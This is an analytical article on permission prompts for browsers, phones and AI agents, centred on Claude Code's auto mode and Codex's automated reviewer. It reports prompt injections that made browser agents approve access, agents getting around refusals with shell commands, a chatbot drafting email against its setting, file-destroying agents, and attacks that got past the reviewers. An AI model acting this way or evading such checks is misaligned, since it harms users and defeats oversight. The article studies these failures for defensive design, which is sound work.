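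Chrome has recently added buttons for location, the camera and the microphone. A website decides where to put the button, and the browser controls most of its appearance. The rules come from *The HTML Permission Elements*, a draft by WICG, a community group that develops proposals for web features, and they closely resemble those of 2012. The browser disables the button for half a second after it appears or moves, and for as long as anything covers it. The button's text must contrast with its background, and the browser ignores clicks generated by the page's own script.

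Google's *Introducing the &lt;geolocation&gt; HTML element* (2026) announced the location button for Chrome 144 in January. A combined camera and microphone button followed in July, and separate buttons for each arrived in September with Google's *Chrome 153* (2026).

The first click on Chrome's button opens an ordinary permission dialog, whereas a click on an access control gadget grants access by itself. The dialog at least appears just after the user has shown interest in the feature. Android 17's location button is closer to the 2012 design.

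Companies that tried an earlier version of Chrome's button reported good results. The property site Immobiliare.it had 20% more successful location requests. At ZapImóveis, another property site, 54.4% of users who had previously blocked access restored it when they saw the button. Zoom reported 46.9% fewer camera and microphone errors. These figures measure how often the feature worked. Most of those users probably wanted it to work, but nobody reported whether users later regretted giving access.

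### What people do with Chrome's prompts

Ordinary prompts do much worse. *Websites Need Your Permission Too* (Harbach, 2024) analysed 28 days of data from more than 100 million desktop installations of Chrome. Users ignored 42.7% of permission prompts and closed another 33.9% without answering. They allowed 14.6% and blocked 8.8%.

Android users in the six-week study by Bonné and colleagues granted 84% of requests. The comparison with Chrome is loose, because a phone's dialog covers the app until the user responds, and people usually choose an app more deliberately than a web page. Still, the Chrome figures show that people don't automatically press "allow" when they can easily carry on without answering.

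For the four most common permissions, 83.9% of prompts appeared when the user had not interacted with the page in the previous five seconds. The table shows how often users allowed each kind of request.

| Permission | Allowed with no recent interaction | Allowed after a recent interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Notifications | 10.4% | 19.9% |
| Location | 9.0% | 27.4% |
| Microphone | 60.9% | 65.1% |
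| Camera | 66.8% | 70.3% |

Having just clicked on something doesn't seem to help people make better decisions about permission prompts. Harbach also surveyed 25,706 Chrome users immediately after they dealt with a prompt, and found no substantial difference between those who had just clicked and those who hadn't in whether they had a sensible reason for their decision or knew why the site was asking. The click could have been anywhere on the page, perhaps to close a cookie notice, so it is much weaker evidence of what someone wants than a click on a button labelled "use my location".

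Google has also tried making unwanted prompts less conspicuous. *Shhh...be quiet!* (Bilogrevic and colleagues, 2021) tested a quieter notification prompt in a study of more than 40 million users. According to *Don't Interrupt Me* (Harbach, Bilogrevic and colleagues, 2024), Chrome used it on the 5% of sites with the lowest grant rates, and for users who had refused three prompts in a row within 28 days. The average refusal rate fell by 30% and the average grant rate by only 5%, so most of the lost prompts were unwanted.

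Harbach and colleagues then replaced those fixed triggers with a model that runs on the user's device. It was correct for 99% of the prompts it quieted, and it quieted 96% of the notification prompts it should have. In a survey of about 13,100 people, 84% found quieting at least moderately helpful and 10% felt very or extremely uneasy about it. However, 51% hadn't noticed the quiet prompt. The 99% figure may therefore overstate the model's accuracy, since people can't allow a request they never saw.

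Chrome now also blocks a site's requests for a week after a user has closed its prompt three times. *Chrome for Android tests gesture-only permission prompts to block notification popups* (Venkat, 2026) describes a test that silences any request made before the user has interacted with the page. According to *Lighter notification prompts on Android* (Agarwal and Sartori, 2026), notification prompts on Android no longer block the page from Chrome 155 onward, and they disappear if the user ignores them.

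Google's *Reducing notification overload for a quieter browsing experience in Chrome* reports that users interact with less than 1% of notifications. Chrome now withdraws notification permission from sites a user hasn't visited recently and limits the worst senders to 1,000 messages a minute. Buonomo, Li and Davawala (2026), in *The multi-layered defenses that harden Chrome against abusive notifications*, credit such measures with removing over 7 billion Android notifications a day in 2026. They don't give the total number of notifications, so it is hard to tell how large a reduction this is.

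Quieting permission requests works because most websites remain usable when the user ignores a request. But an agent that needs approval to continue may stop working until somebody answers.

### Access that follows no click

The main objection to permission buttons is that many legitimate uses don't follow a click. A backup app copies files while the user is asleep, and a cycling app may take a photo every kilometre.

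Roesner and colleagues examined 100 popular Android apps and found that 91 needed access only in direct response to something the user did. Of the other nine, three could use a schedule button, which the researchers proposed for jobs such as a backup every 12 hours. The user would set the time or place for access, and the system would refuse it otherwise. A fourth app could embed another app's display instead of reading that app's data. The remaining five needed permanent access, for example to intercept incoming texts.

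Micinski and colleagues found background access more common in their 150 apps than Roesner and colleagues had. Apps synchronised contacts, read registration codes from incoming texts and blocked calls from blacklisted numbers, all without the user tapping anything related. The results differ partly because Roesner and colleagues counted what apps needed for their intended purpose, while Micinski and colleagues recorded what apps did. Micinski and colleagues concluded that a click can serve as permission for the access it leads to, but not for later background access.

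People may misunderstand what they have approved in advance. Roesner and colleagues showed survey respondents an app that automatically sends a text after a missed call. Sixty-two percent wrongly believed that Android let the app send texts only after missed calls. A schedule button can't handle every event like a missed call, but the mistake shows that people expect a permission to cover only the task they granted it for.

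### The procedure applied to an agent

If an agent can use someone's calendar, files and bank account, the host can ask Felt's five questions about each tool call, much as a phone's designer would ask them about each permission.

Deleting a file is the easiest case. If the host moves deleted files to a recycling folder and keeps a list, the user can restore them. The host can then allow deletions automatically, whether the user or the agent had the idea. But to keep deletions reversible, the host must stop the agent from emptying the folder or using a command that erases files permanently. The number of files matters too, because restoring one takes a moment but sorting through 4,000 could take days.

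Reversibility also matters to people who use agents. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, found that they cared about whether they could undo an agent's action and work out afterwards what had happened.

The same reasoning applies to an email draft, which the user can discard. In mid-2026, Michael and Roesner saw the Claude chatbot create a draft without asking, although they had set that permission to "Needs approval". Granting permission for drafts automatically is reasonable, but the setting should have shown that, because a user who sees "Needs approval" will expect to be asked.

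Reading a calendar is harder to classify because nobody can undo a disclosure, and its severity depends on what the agent does next. Telling the user that Thursday is free does no harm, but mentioning a medical appointment to a client could do a lot. Felt's question about severity is meant to have one answer for each permission, but here the answer depends on who receives the information.

It is also difficult to determine who started the action. If the user types "Am I free on Thursday?", the host could treat the sentence like a selection in a picker and let the agent read only Thursday's calendar. However, the sentence needs interpretation, whereas a picker records exactly what the user selected. The agent may also read the calendar without any such request, and the host often can't tell from the tool call who initiated it. On phones, asking who started the action helped keep almost a quarter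 of permissions out of dialogs.

Bill payments can avoid this problem under the fourth question, because the user can alter a payment before it goes out. The host can show a review screen with the recipient, amount and account. The user corrects any mistakes and presses "Pay", and the host sends exactly the payment on the screen. This works even if the agent proposed the payment, as long as the user is there to check it and the agent can't press the button.

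### When the agent can press the button

Many agents operate a browser or a whole computer by clicking and typing as a person would. In all 70 attack runs reported in *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026), text planted on a web page led browser agents to approve access their users had never requested.

The 2012 design would block such clicks, since it doesn't let one program generate input for another. But it would also prevent the agent from operating any other app. A better rule might let the agent click on ordinary controls but require physical input from the user for buttons that grant access. The operating system could enforce this for buttons it draws itself. It would have more trouble with a "Pay" button on a bank's website, because the website draws that button as part of the page.

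The bank can't easily help either. According to *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), an agent inherits the user's whole logged-in session, so a site's records don't distinguish the agent's actions from the user's. The bank could send a confirmation request to the user's phone, provided the agent can't control the phone too. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a guide to Anthropic's coding agent, advises against using browser automation for financial transfers unless a person can confirm them independently.

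When Claude Code controls a computer, it hides the terminal, where its approval prompts appear, from the screenshots sent to the model. This keeps the prompts from feeding back into the model, but putting the approval button on a separate device is safer because the agent has no way to press it.

A browser can also let an agent bypass the host's approval prompts. Michael and Roesner found that ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action covered by a permission. In agent mode, ChatGPT used Gmail freely through a remote browser for which they could set no permissions. The two ways to send a text message pose the same problem, but here the model may choose the route while it works.

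### A job that runs while the user sleeps

A scheduled overnight job has to run without the user approving it at the time, so Felt's last question leads to permission in advance, which Felt and colleagues recommended only when nothing else would work. A schedule button is better if the job is predictable. For example, a user could use it to let an agent copy new invoices from one folder to an accounting program at 2 a.m. each night, and the host could block access to anything else.

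This doesn't work for a job such as "deal with the overdue invoices". The agent might need to look up a contract, write to a customer or offer more time to pay, depending on what it finds. The user can't approve those steps individually before anyone knows what they are. A grant broad enough to cover them all would be much like the list of permissions Android used to show when a user installed an app.

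The host could instead apply the procedure to each step as it comes up and, if a step needs a review screen or a dialog, hold it until morning. The agent would then finish more overnight if the user could undo more of the work.

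## Coding agents that ask before each command

Coding agents work in many small steps, such as editing a file, installing a package or running tests, and programmers have had more practice than anyone else at approving such steps one by one. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) explains that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, originally asked for permission before every file change and every shell command (a line of text that tells the computer to run a program). In August 2026, Anthropic replaced these prompts with an automated reviewer as the default for most subscribers and published data on how people had been answering them.

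### What the programmer sees

Suppose Claude Code is about to run a project's tests. The prompt shows a short description, "Run the test suite", and the command, npm test. The user can approve the command once, approve it and every later command that starts the same way, or refuse. Some prompts also offer to switch to the automated reviewer. Commands that only read, such as listing a folder or searching a file, usually run without a prompt.

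According to Anthropic's documentation, choosing "don't ask again" for a shell command saves an allow rule, which lets matching commands run in all later sessions on that project. Approval to edit files lasts only until the session ends.

An allow rule is similar to Android's first-use prompt because one answer covers later requests. But Android's prompt covered a type of data, while an allow rule covers any command that matches a text pattern. The rule `npm test *`, where the asterisk stands for any text, is fairly narrow. The rule `python *` covers any program the agent can write in Python, including one that deletes the user's files or sends them to a stranger.

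### What users approve and what they reject

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%.

A high approval rate alone doesn't prove habituation. Anthropic accepts that most of the commands are probably safe, but thinks the rate is high enough to suggest that many people click without reading. Claude Code can also present a plan for the whole task for approval before it starts, and Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of these plans.

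The contrast shows that people using Claude Code are willing to say no. It's weaker evidence that they overlook dangerous commands, because people have more reasons to reject a plan than a command. For example, a programmer may reject a safe plan because it would put the code in the wrong place. Plans are also easier to read than commands.

*SWE-chat* (2026) covers about two million tool calls from logs of real coding sessions. The call that presents a plan made up 0.1% of all calls but 14.7% of the last calls before the agent's turn ended. *SWE-chat* interprets this as a sign that users often interrupt between planning and execution. However, the tool's design must account for some of the difference, because an agent has to stop for an answer after presenting a plan.

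The allow rules are better evidence that people find the prompts a burden. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands by hand, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic adds that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have a rule like the one for Python, which it considers practically the same as allowing any command. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with a rule. If they are percentages of all users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote one broad enough to run any code. If they are percentages of those with a rule, about half of them did, or about a quarter of all users.

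Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start with all prompts switched off, and that 62% of users have either switched prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. The 62% figure is hard to interpret because it counts users who stopped prompts only for npm test together with users who stopped all of them.

Programmers who stop approving each command may still supervise the agent by interrupting it. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports earlier Anthropic data in which new users let Claude Code run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, at around 9% of steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users letting the agent work and stepping in when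 something goes wrong. That is a reasonable way to supervise a long edit, but a command that erases a folder may finish before anyone can interrupt it.

### One dangerous command per tester

To test whether people read the prompts, Anthropic planted a dangerous command among them. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study, which took place in an environment built for the purpose. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the evaluation concerned permission prompts.

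Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed. The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

Anthropic also reported that the reviewer alone blocked 800 commands and the testers alone blocked six. The other numbers in this table follow by subtraction.

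| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The human testers caught only 5% of the dangerous commands that the reviewer had allowed (6 of 116), compared with 15% of those it had blocked (137 of 937). If the mistakes had been independent, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116. Some commands were probably hard for both to recognize as dangerous. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), only six more than the reviewer alone.

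Testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed the same. This looks like habituation, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. It is fair if the research company chose at random when to show the command. Otherwise, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have included more people who click quickly. Anthropic's article doesn't report how the company chose the timing or how many testers were in the later group.

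Even if habituation caused the whole drop, it accounts for only a small part of the failure. If everyone had stayed as alert as the early group, about 83% of the dangerous commands would still have got through. Some testers may have brought the habit from their ordinary work, but the experiment can't show whether they did.

### How far to trust the result

Anthropic ran the experiment itself and published it a week before making the reviewer the default. The outside research company recorded the testers' answers, which reduces the risk of a biased count, but the experiment's design could still favour the reviewer.

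I would be more worried about the stakes, if this were a first-person account; the testers had no project of their own to lose.

Someone working in a disposable environment has little reason to fear a command that deletes files, and may approve it just to get on with the task. But people who know they are being evaluated often take more care than usual. The experiment can't show which effect was larger.

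Each person saw only one planted command, so the 13.6% could mean that about one tester in seven read every prompt, or that every tester read about one prompt in seven. Choosing careful people to supervise agents could help only in the first case. The published comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so a tester who refused everything would have scored 100%, as would a reviewer that blocked everything.

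The testers' expertise is also uncertain. Anthropic calls them professional testers in its text but paid developers in the caption of its chart, which Willison (2026) reproduces in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Someone who tests websites for a living may not recognize a destructive shell command.

These weaknesses affect the size of the gap more than its direction. If programmers working on their own projects caught such commands three times as often as the testers did, they would still catch only about 41% of them. The result does not apply to someone who reads every prompt. Anthropic wrote that an earlier version of the reviewer, which missed 17% of 52 real cases of overreach, was "arguably a regression" for people who approve every action carefully.

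Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, accepts that the reviewer is better than constant approval requests, but notes that it let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

### Damage to real files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Claude Code accounted for 97 of the reports, Codex for 61 and eleven other products for the rest. Of the 290 reports, 158 involved confirmed harm, and the others described a demonstrated attack or a weakness that could lead to harm.

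Inadequate user review was among the causes in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to act without approval, which programmers call "YOLO mode". In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the command. Six reports involved both.

In most of the 105 cases, no prompt appeared, so the problem was not that someone misread one. Zhong and colleagues think people switch approvals off to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In a related case, a Cursor user turned off deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

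Public reports can't show how often agents damage files or how much approval reduces the risk, because people who lose a week's work are likely to complain, while those who refuse a bad command have little to report. Review was also the least common of the study's three sources of trouble. The model's mistakes contributed to 168 reports, and weaknesses in the software around it to 218.

The reports do show how much damage a wrong approval can cause. In the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the user had recovered, the damage was at least partly unrecoverable in 40%, took substantial effort to repair in 29%, and was easy to undo in 31%.

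### Careful with code, less careful with commands

Two surveys from autumn 2026 asked programmers how they handle approvals. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. By type of action, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

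Of the developers who checked most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Checking the code doesn't make up for approving commands without close review, because a command can send a password to an outside server without leaving any trace in the code.

Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users might both hear more stories and approve more commands. The survey can't establish whether hearing of a problem or approving without close review came first.

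*Let the Agent Do It?* surveyed 107 practitioners about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. The 48% figure is hard to reconcile with an experiment in which 86% of participants approved a clearly dangerous command. Those participants were different people with less to lose, which may explain part of the difference, but people also tend to overstate how careful they are, as the early Android studies found.

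Approving a command without close review is sometimes reasonable. Someone who has seen an agent run the same tests twenty times gains little from studying the command again. Both surveys also rely on volunteers, and Wu and colleagues discarded about two thirds of their 583 submissions, many because people had finished implausibly fast.

### Too many prompts

A third of the practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. One said the agent kept asking for similar permissions, and "after that, I stopped caring". Another complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of using an agent.

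The best evidence from tracking the same people over time comes from code review. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) examined 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly checked code submitted by agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on individual lines. Approval of code written by people fell in the same projects over the same period, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general. They may have learned, correctly, that the agents' code was usually fine. Reviewing a finished change is also slower and more deliberate than answering a prompt.

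The natural remedy is to ask less often, and *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes products that do. Codex, GitHub Copilot's agent mode and Claude Code with its sandbox enabled let commands run freely inside a sandbox and ask the user only when a command would reach outside it. A research system called IsolateGPT groups related actions into one decision.

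However, sandboxes also cause prompts. Zhong and colleagues found reports of sandboxes blocking test suites and project builds. The agent's software then offers to rerun the failed command without the sandbox, and after enough of these offers, some users turn the sandbox off.

### Commands that hide their effects

Even a programmer with plenty of time and only one prompt to answer may be unable to judge it. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, a user asked Codex to replace one word in a file. The prompt showed a chain of commands that checked whether the file existed, prepared an error message, made the replacement and searched the file for both words. The prompt also included an option to stop asking about "sed -i", a command that can edit any file the agent can reach, so a user who accepted would have approved far more than the task needed.

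Short commands can be just as opaque. "python3 setup.py" runs whatever code is in the file setup.py, even though it looks like a routine installation step. A command that builds a project may also run code from a package that an attacker has tampered with, and the user can't tell this from reading the command.

Showing developers a command's effects would help more than showing the command itself. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspect diffs, which show line by line what changed in a file, less often approved four of the seven types of action without close review. The four included destructive commands and access to sensitive files. Careful developers may be more inclined both to inspect diffs and to review actions closely, but a diff does give them something concrete to check.

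Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes in a separate area, shows which files each command touched, and lets the user accept or discard the changes at the end. It asks beforehand only about sensitive access, such as reading a private key, because disclosing a secret can't be undone. In eight of 11 tests with hidden damage, the agents noticed the damage and reversed it. In the other three, the changes were still waiting for the user's review. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded as often as they did without YoloFS, with fewer interruptions.

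YoloFS makes file changes reversible, so the user no longer has to predict what a command will do. It can't recall an email or restore a deleted record in a company's online database, so those actions would still need some other check.

### Deadlines

Some people choose not to read permission prompts so they can finish sooner. A practitioner in *Let the Agent Do It?* described having three hours to deliver something and said, "I'm not going to read anything." Another often approved requests without much thought when rushing.

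Half of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues agreed that they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Those who felt more pressure to keep up with others were somewhat more likely to agree (a weak rank correlation of 0.21). The question was about code, but someone who accepts unfamiliar code to save time seems unlikely to investigate an unfamiliar command.

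Showing fewer prompts helps a programmer who is tired of them, and showing a command's effects helps one who can't interpret it. Neither does much for a programmer with a deadline, who can ignore even a rare, clear prompt. A manager could allow more time for supervision. Otherwise, the protection has to come from limits on the agent that apply whatever the programmer clicks.

Deadlines also make past approvals a poor guide to what people want. Software that learns from a user's answers might infer that someone who approved fifty commands in a hurry would be happy to have them all approved automatically. For this reason, *Let the Agent Do It?* warns against treating repeated approval as a stable preference.

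### What approval still achieves

People do object when an agent misunderstands them. Among the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues, 65% said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, and 51% because it had changed more than they asked, while only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. Asking users about the plan makes good use of their attention, because they know best what the task was and most can tell when the agent is solving the wrong problem without being experts in shell commands.

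Approval may also work for actions that are both rare and serious. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 77% of practitioners said they checked more carefully when an agent asked to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests. The testers in Anthropic's experiment mostly approved dangerous commands, but the same dialog also appeared for dozens of harmless ones. A dialog that appeared only for serious actions might get more attention, as Felt and colleagues argued for phones, but none of these studies tested that with a coding agent. Anthropic still recommends that people review changes to important live systems themselves.

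If nobody answers the prompt, the command doesn't run. This protects a user who is away, but it leaves the agent idle.

Refusing a command stops only that command, and the agent may reach the same result with another. One practitioner refused several of Codex's requests, then found that it had stopped asking and carried on. The practitioner couldn't tell whether Codex was still respecting the refusals. Zhong and colleagues found 77 reports in which an agent's shell commands bypassed the rules on its built-in tools. For example, an agent that couldn't open a file with its reading tool could display it with the shell command "cat".

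A user who refuses a command may want the agent to find another way, or may object to the result itself. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends letting people say which they mean. Someone could then forbid an agent to read the password file, or forbid any approach that requires the password. Claude Code lets users attach a reason to a refusal, which can make the distinction clear to the model. But as Anthropic's documentation explains, written instructions affect only what the model tries to do. To block other ways to get the same result, the user needs a rule that the software enforces.

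## Automated reviewers that decide in the user's place

A model that approves or blocks an agent's actions can predict how the user would have decided, or it can judge whether the action is safe and fits what the user asked for. Researchers have tested prediction on requests for personal data, and the makers of the main coding agents have built reviewers that judge the action.

### Predicting the user's answer

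In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu and colleagues recruited 205 people in the United States to train an imaginary personal assistant. Participants saw 20 queries, such as one to retrieve last year's tax filing, and decided which data the assistant could share with which tool. They could answer "always" or "never", or allow or refuse once and have the assistant ask again next time.

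The researchers then built a predictor from two parts. The first was a language model that received a description of the person (including age range, education and attitude to privacy) and the person's earlier decisions, and returned an answer with a confidence score. The second used collaborative filtering, the method behind many shopping and film recommendations. It found people who had answered similarly and used their answers to predict the person's missing ones. The researchers added the most reliable of these predictions to the language model's prompt.

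The predictor, which combined a language model with collaborative filtering, matched people's answers to new queries 85.1% of the time, only slightly better than the language model alone (84.4%) or collaborative filtering alone (83.3%). It would have shared 15.2% of the data that people wanted to withhold and withheld 14.8% of the data they were willing to share.

Accuracy rose to 94.4% when the researchers kept only the most confident predictions, but those covered just 25.9% of requests. Out of 100 requests, an assistant that followed this rule would decide about 26, get one or two of those wrong, and still leave the user to answer the other 74.

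The predictor was right 66.9% of the time when it had no past decisions to learn from. Approving everything would have been slightly more accurate, at 69%, because participants allowed 5,244 of the 7,563 requests in the data. But it would also have released all the data people wanted to withhold, while the predictor released only 31% of it. A history of one to four queries raised the predictor's accuracy to 77.7%.

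All these figures leave out the answers in which people wanted the assistant to ask again. When a tool needed the data, participants chose "always" 34% of the time and "never" 11%, so more than half the time they wanted to be asked again. The 85.1% therefore measures how well a program can predict the decisions of people who were already willing to give a permanent answer.

A predictor also learns people's mistakes. When participants wrongly believed that a tool needed certain data, they shared it about 78% of the time, and a predictor that imitates them will overshare too. Predictors also work poorly for people who judge each request separately, as first-use prompts did on Android. One participant shared freely about travel and health but usually refused in finance and shopping, and the predictor was right about that person only 49% of the time.

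### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Auto mode, Anthropic's reviewer for Claude Code, compares each action with the user's instructions and a list of dangers. It doesn't learn what the user tends to approve.

One of Anthropic's own incidents shows how this works. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", which are parallel versions of a project's code. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked out the ones that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on the local computer. Under the procedure in Anthropic's current documentation, the command would go through these steps:

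1. Claude Code applies the user's own rules. A deny rule blocks the command and an ask rule brings up a prompt. An allow rule lets it run, but auto mode sets aside rules as broad as `python *`.
2. Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit the project's own files without review, apart from certain protected files. Deleting branches on a server is neither, so the command goes to the reviewer.
3. The reviewer, a separate model, receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the project's file of standing instructions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations or anything that the tools returned.
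4. The reviewer checks the command against its list of dangers and exceptions, then looks for the user's authorization. The deletion is irreversible and the user never mentioned the server, so the reviewer blocks it.
5. The agent receives the reason, with an instruction to find a safer way and not to work around the block. It might delete only the local branches, or ask the user which ones to remove.

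Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the reviewer because a persuasive one ("the user implicitly approved this earlier") could lead to a bad decision. It also withholds tool results because an attacker's planted instructions would appear there. In Anthropic's tests, the reviewer was worse at catching overreach when it received both. Without them, however, the reviewer can't check where a detail came from. If the agent cancels job "abc123", the reviewer can't determine whether the agent found that ID in a search or made it up. A separate program scans tool results for planted instructions and warns the agent about them.

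The version of the reviewer that Anthropic described in March 2026 first made a quick yes-or-no decision that leaned towards blocking, then reasoned at length only about the actions it had flagged. The quick decision alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's staff, and the reasoning step cut this to 0.4%. But the reasoning step also cleared some actions that the quick decision had rightly stopped, which raised misses on the 52 real cases of overreach from 6.6% to 17%, a trade-off Anthropic accepted.

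Some requests should fail whatever the user says in the conversation. Anthropic put sending code or secrets to outsiders in a category that the reviewer must never approve, so a user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. The user can unblock many other dangerous actions, such as deploying to a live system or overwriting a shared project's history (a "force push"), by describing the action precisely. For a force push, the user must name the branch, so "You can force-push" isn't enough. Each approval normally covers one action.

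After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If the user approves the action, auto mode turns back on. The user can also open a list of recently blocked actions and approve one for the agent to retry. In an automated run with nobody to ask, the agent skips the blocked action and carries on with the rest of its work.

Auto mode has since spread beyond programming. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic's guide to Claude's browser extension and desktop app offers three modes: manual approval of each action, automatic review, and no checks. Anthropic says Claude still needs the user's approval for every action on certain websites. Anthropic's published safety data covers only Claude Code. Many mistakes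 there are changes to files that a programmer can restore, while a browser agent's mistakes more often affect other people.

### Codex's reviewer at the sandbox boundary

OpenAI's Codex works in a sandbox that by default lets it read files, edit the project and run local commands, but not access the network. It requests approval only when it needs to go outside the sandbox. *Auto-review*, OpenAI's documentation for Codex's automated reviewer, calls the feature "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The sandbox limits stay the same, and a second agent answers the requests that would otherwise go to the user.

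*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates how an automated reviewer reduces interruptions, using a snapshot of OpenAI's own use. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer route after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Users were therefore interrupted three times instead of 720, in line with OpenAI's report that sessions stop for approval roughly 200 times less often.

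The 99.1% approval rate OpenAI reported for its automated reviewer is higher than the 97% among Claude Code's human users, which Anthropic treated as a sign of careless clicking. A high approval rate alone doesn't show whether a model or a person is reviewing requests carefully. OpenAI also calculated its rate on requests that users had approved, so it partly measures agreement with people who may not have read them.

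OpenAI's tests with dangerous requests are more informative. The reviewer refused 90.3% of invented cases of overreach. It refused 99.3% of invented prompt injection attacks that tried to run code, steal secrets or upload data, but only 90.2% once the researchers included attacks that deleted or altered data. They say most of the attacks it missed were too minor to block. OpenAI wrote and ran these tests itself.

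The two companies made different choices about what their reviewers should check and read.

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What goes ahead without review | Reading, and most edits to the project's files | Anything the sandbox allows |
| What the reviewer receives | The user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the project's instructions | The user's messages, relevant tool calls and their results, and the agent's visible messages |
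| After repeated refusals | Prompts return after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | Codex stops its turn after 3 in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |
| If the user disagrees with a refusal | The user can approve a retry, though some blocks remain | The user can approve one retry, which the reviewer may refuse again |

Codex's reviewer receives tool results, so it could trace where the job number came from, but it also reads text that an attacker may have written. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled it into approving some commands, and they warn against treating it as a guarantee. The reviewer also never checks what happens inside the sandbox, so a model that was hiding its aims could do harm there. Such a model could also write a request that looked innocent.

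### Tests by outsiders

Anthropic hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to attack auto mode for two weeks. According to Anthropic, Apollo inserted invented attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared some of those that succeeded. Anthropic then improved the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo tested it again on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The improved reviewer caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across all the attacks, the share missed fell from 12% to 7%.

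The 7% includes the attacks that Anthropic had studied. If 12% of the unseen attacks also went undetected at first, the changes Anthropic reports would leave about 8% of them undetected (half of 12%, plus 2% of 88%), so most of the improvement seems to be real. The figure is weak evidence about ordinary use, because Apollo designed its attacks to find the reviewer's weak points. Anthropic considers these attacks more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

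Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each against several models. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex with Auto-review.

This result is only weak evidence that auto mode works, because the Claude models resisted almost all the attacks without it. With every check switched off, attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models only 0.09% of the time. If that average covers the same three models, it comes to two successes in 2,160 attempts. The test offers better evidence for OpenAI's reviewer. With full access and no reviewer, attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 19.03% of the time, more than three times the rate with Auto-review, although the sandbox may account for part of the difference.

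Even with zero successes, the true success rate for attacks of this kind could still be about 4% if only the 72 scenarios count as independent, since ten runs of one scenario are much alike. Trajectory Labs' attackers had optimized their attacks against an older Claude model, and OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer soon after the test. Willison asked for more independent confirmation. Later in August, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack that got past auto mode.

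Anthropic also looked for harm in real use by having a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. All came from users who had agreed to such analysis. Serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

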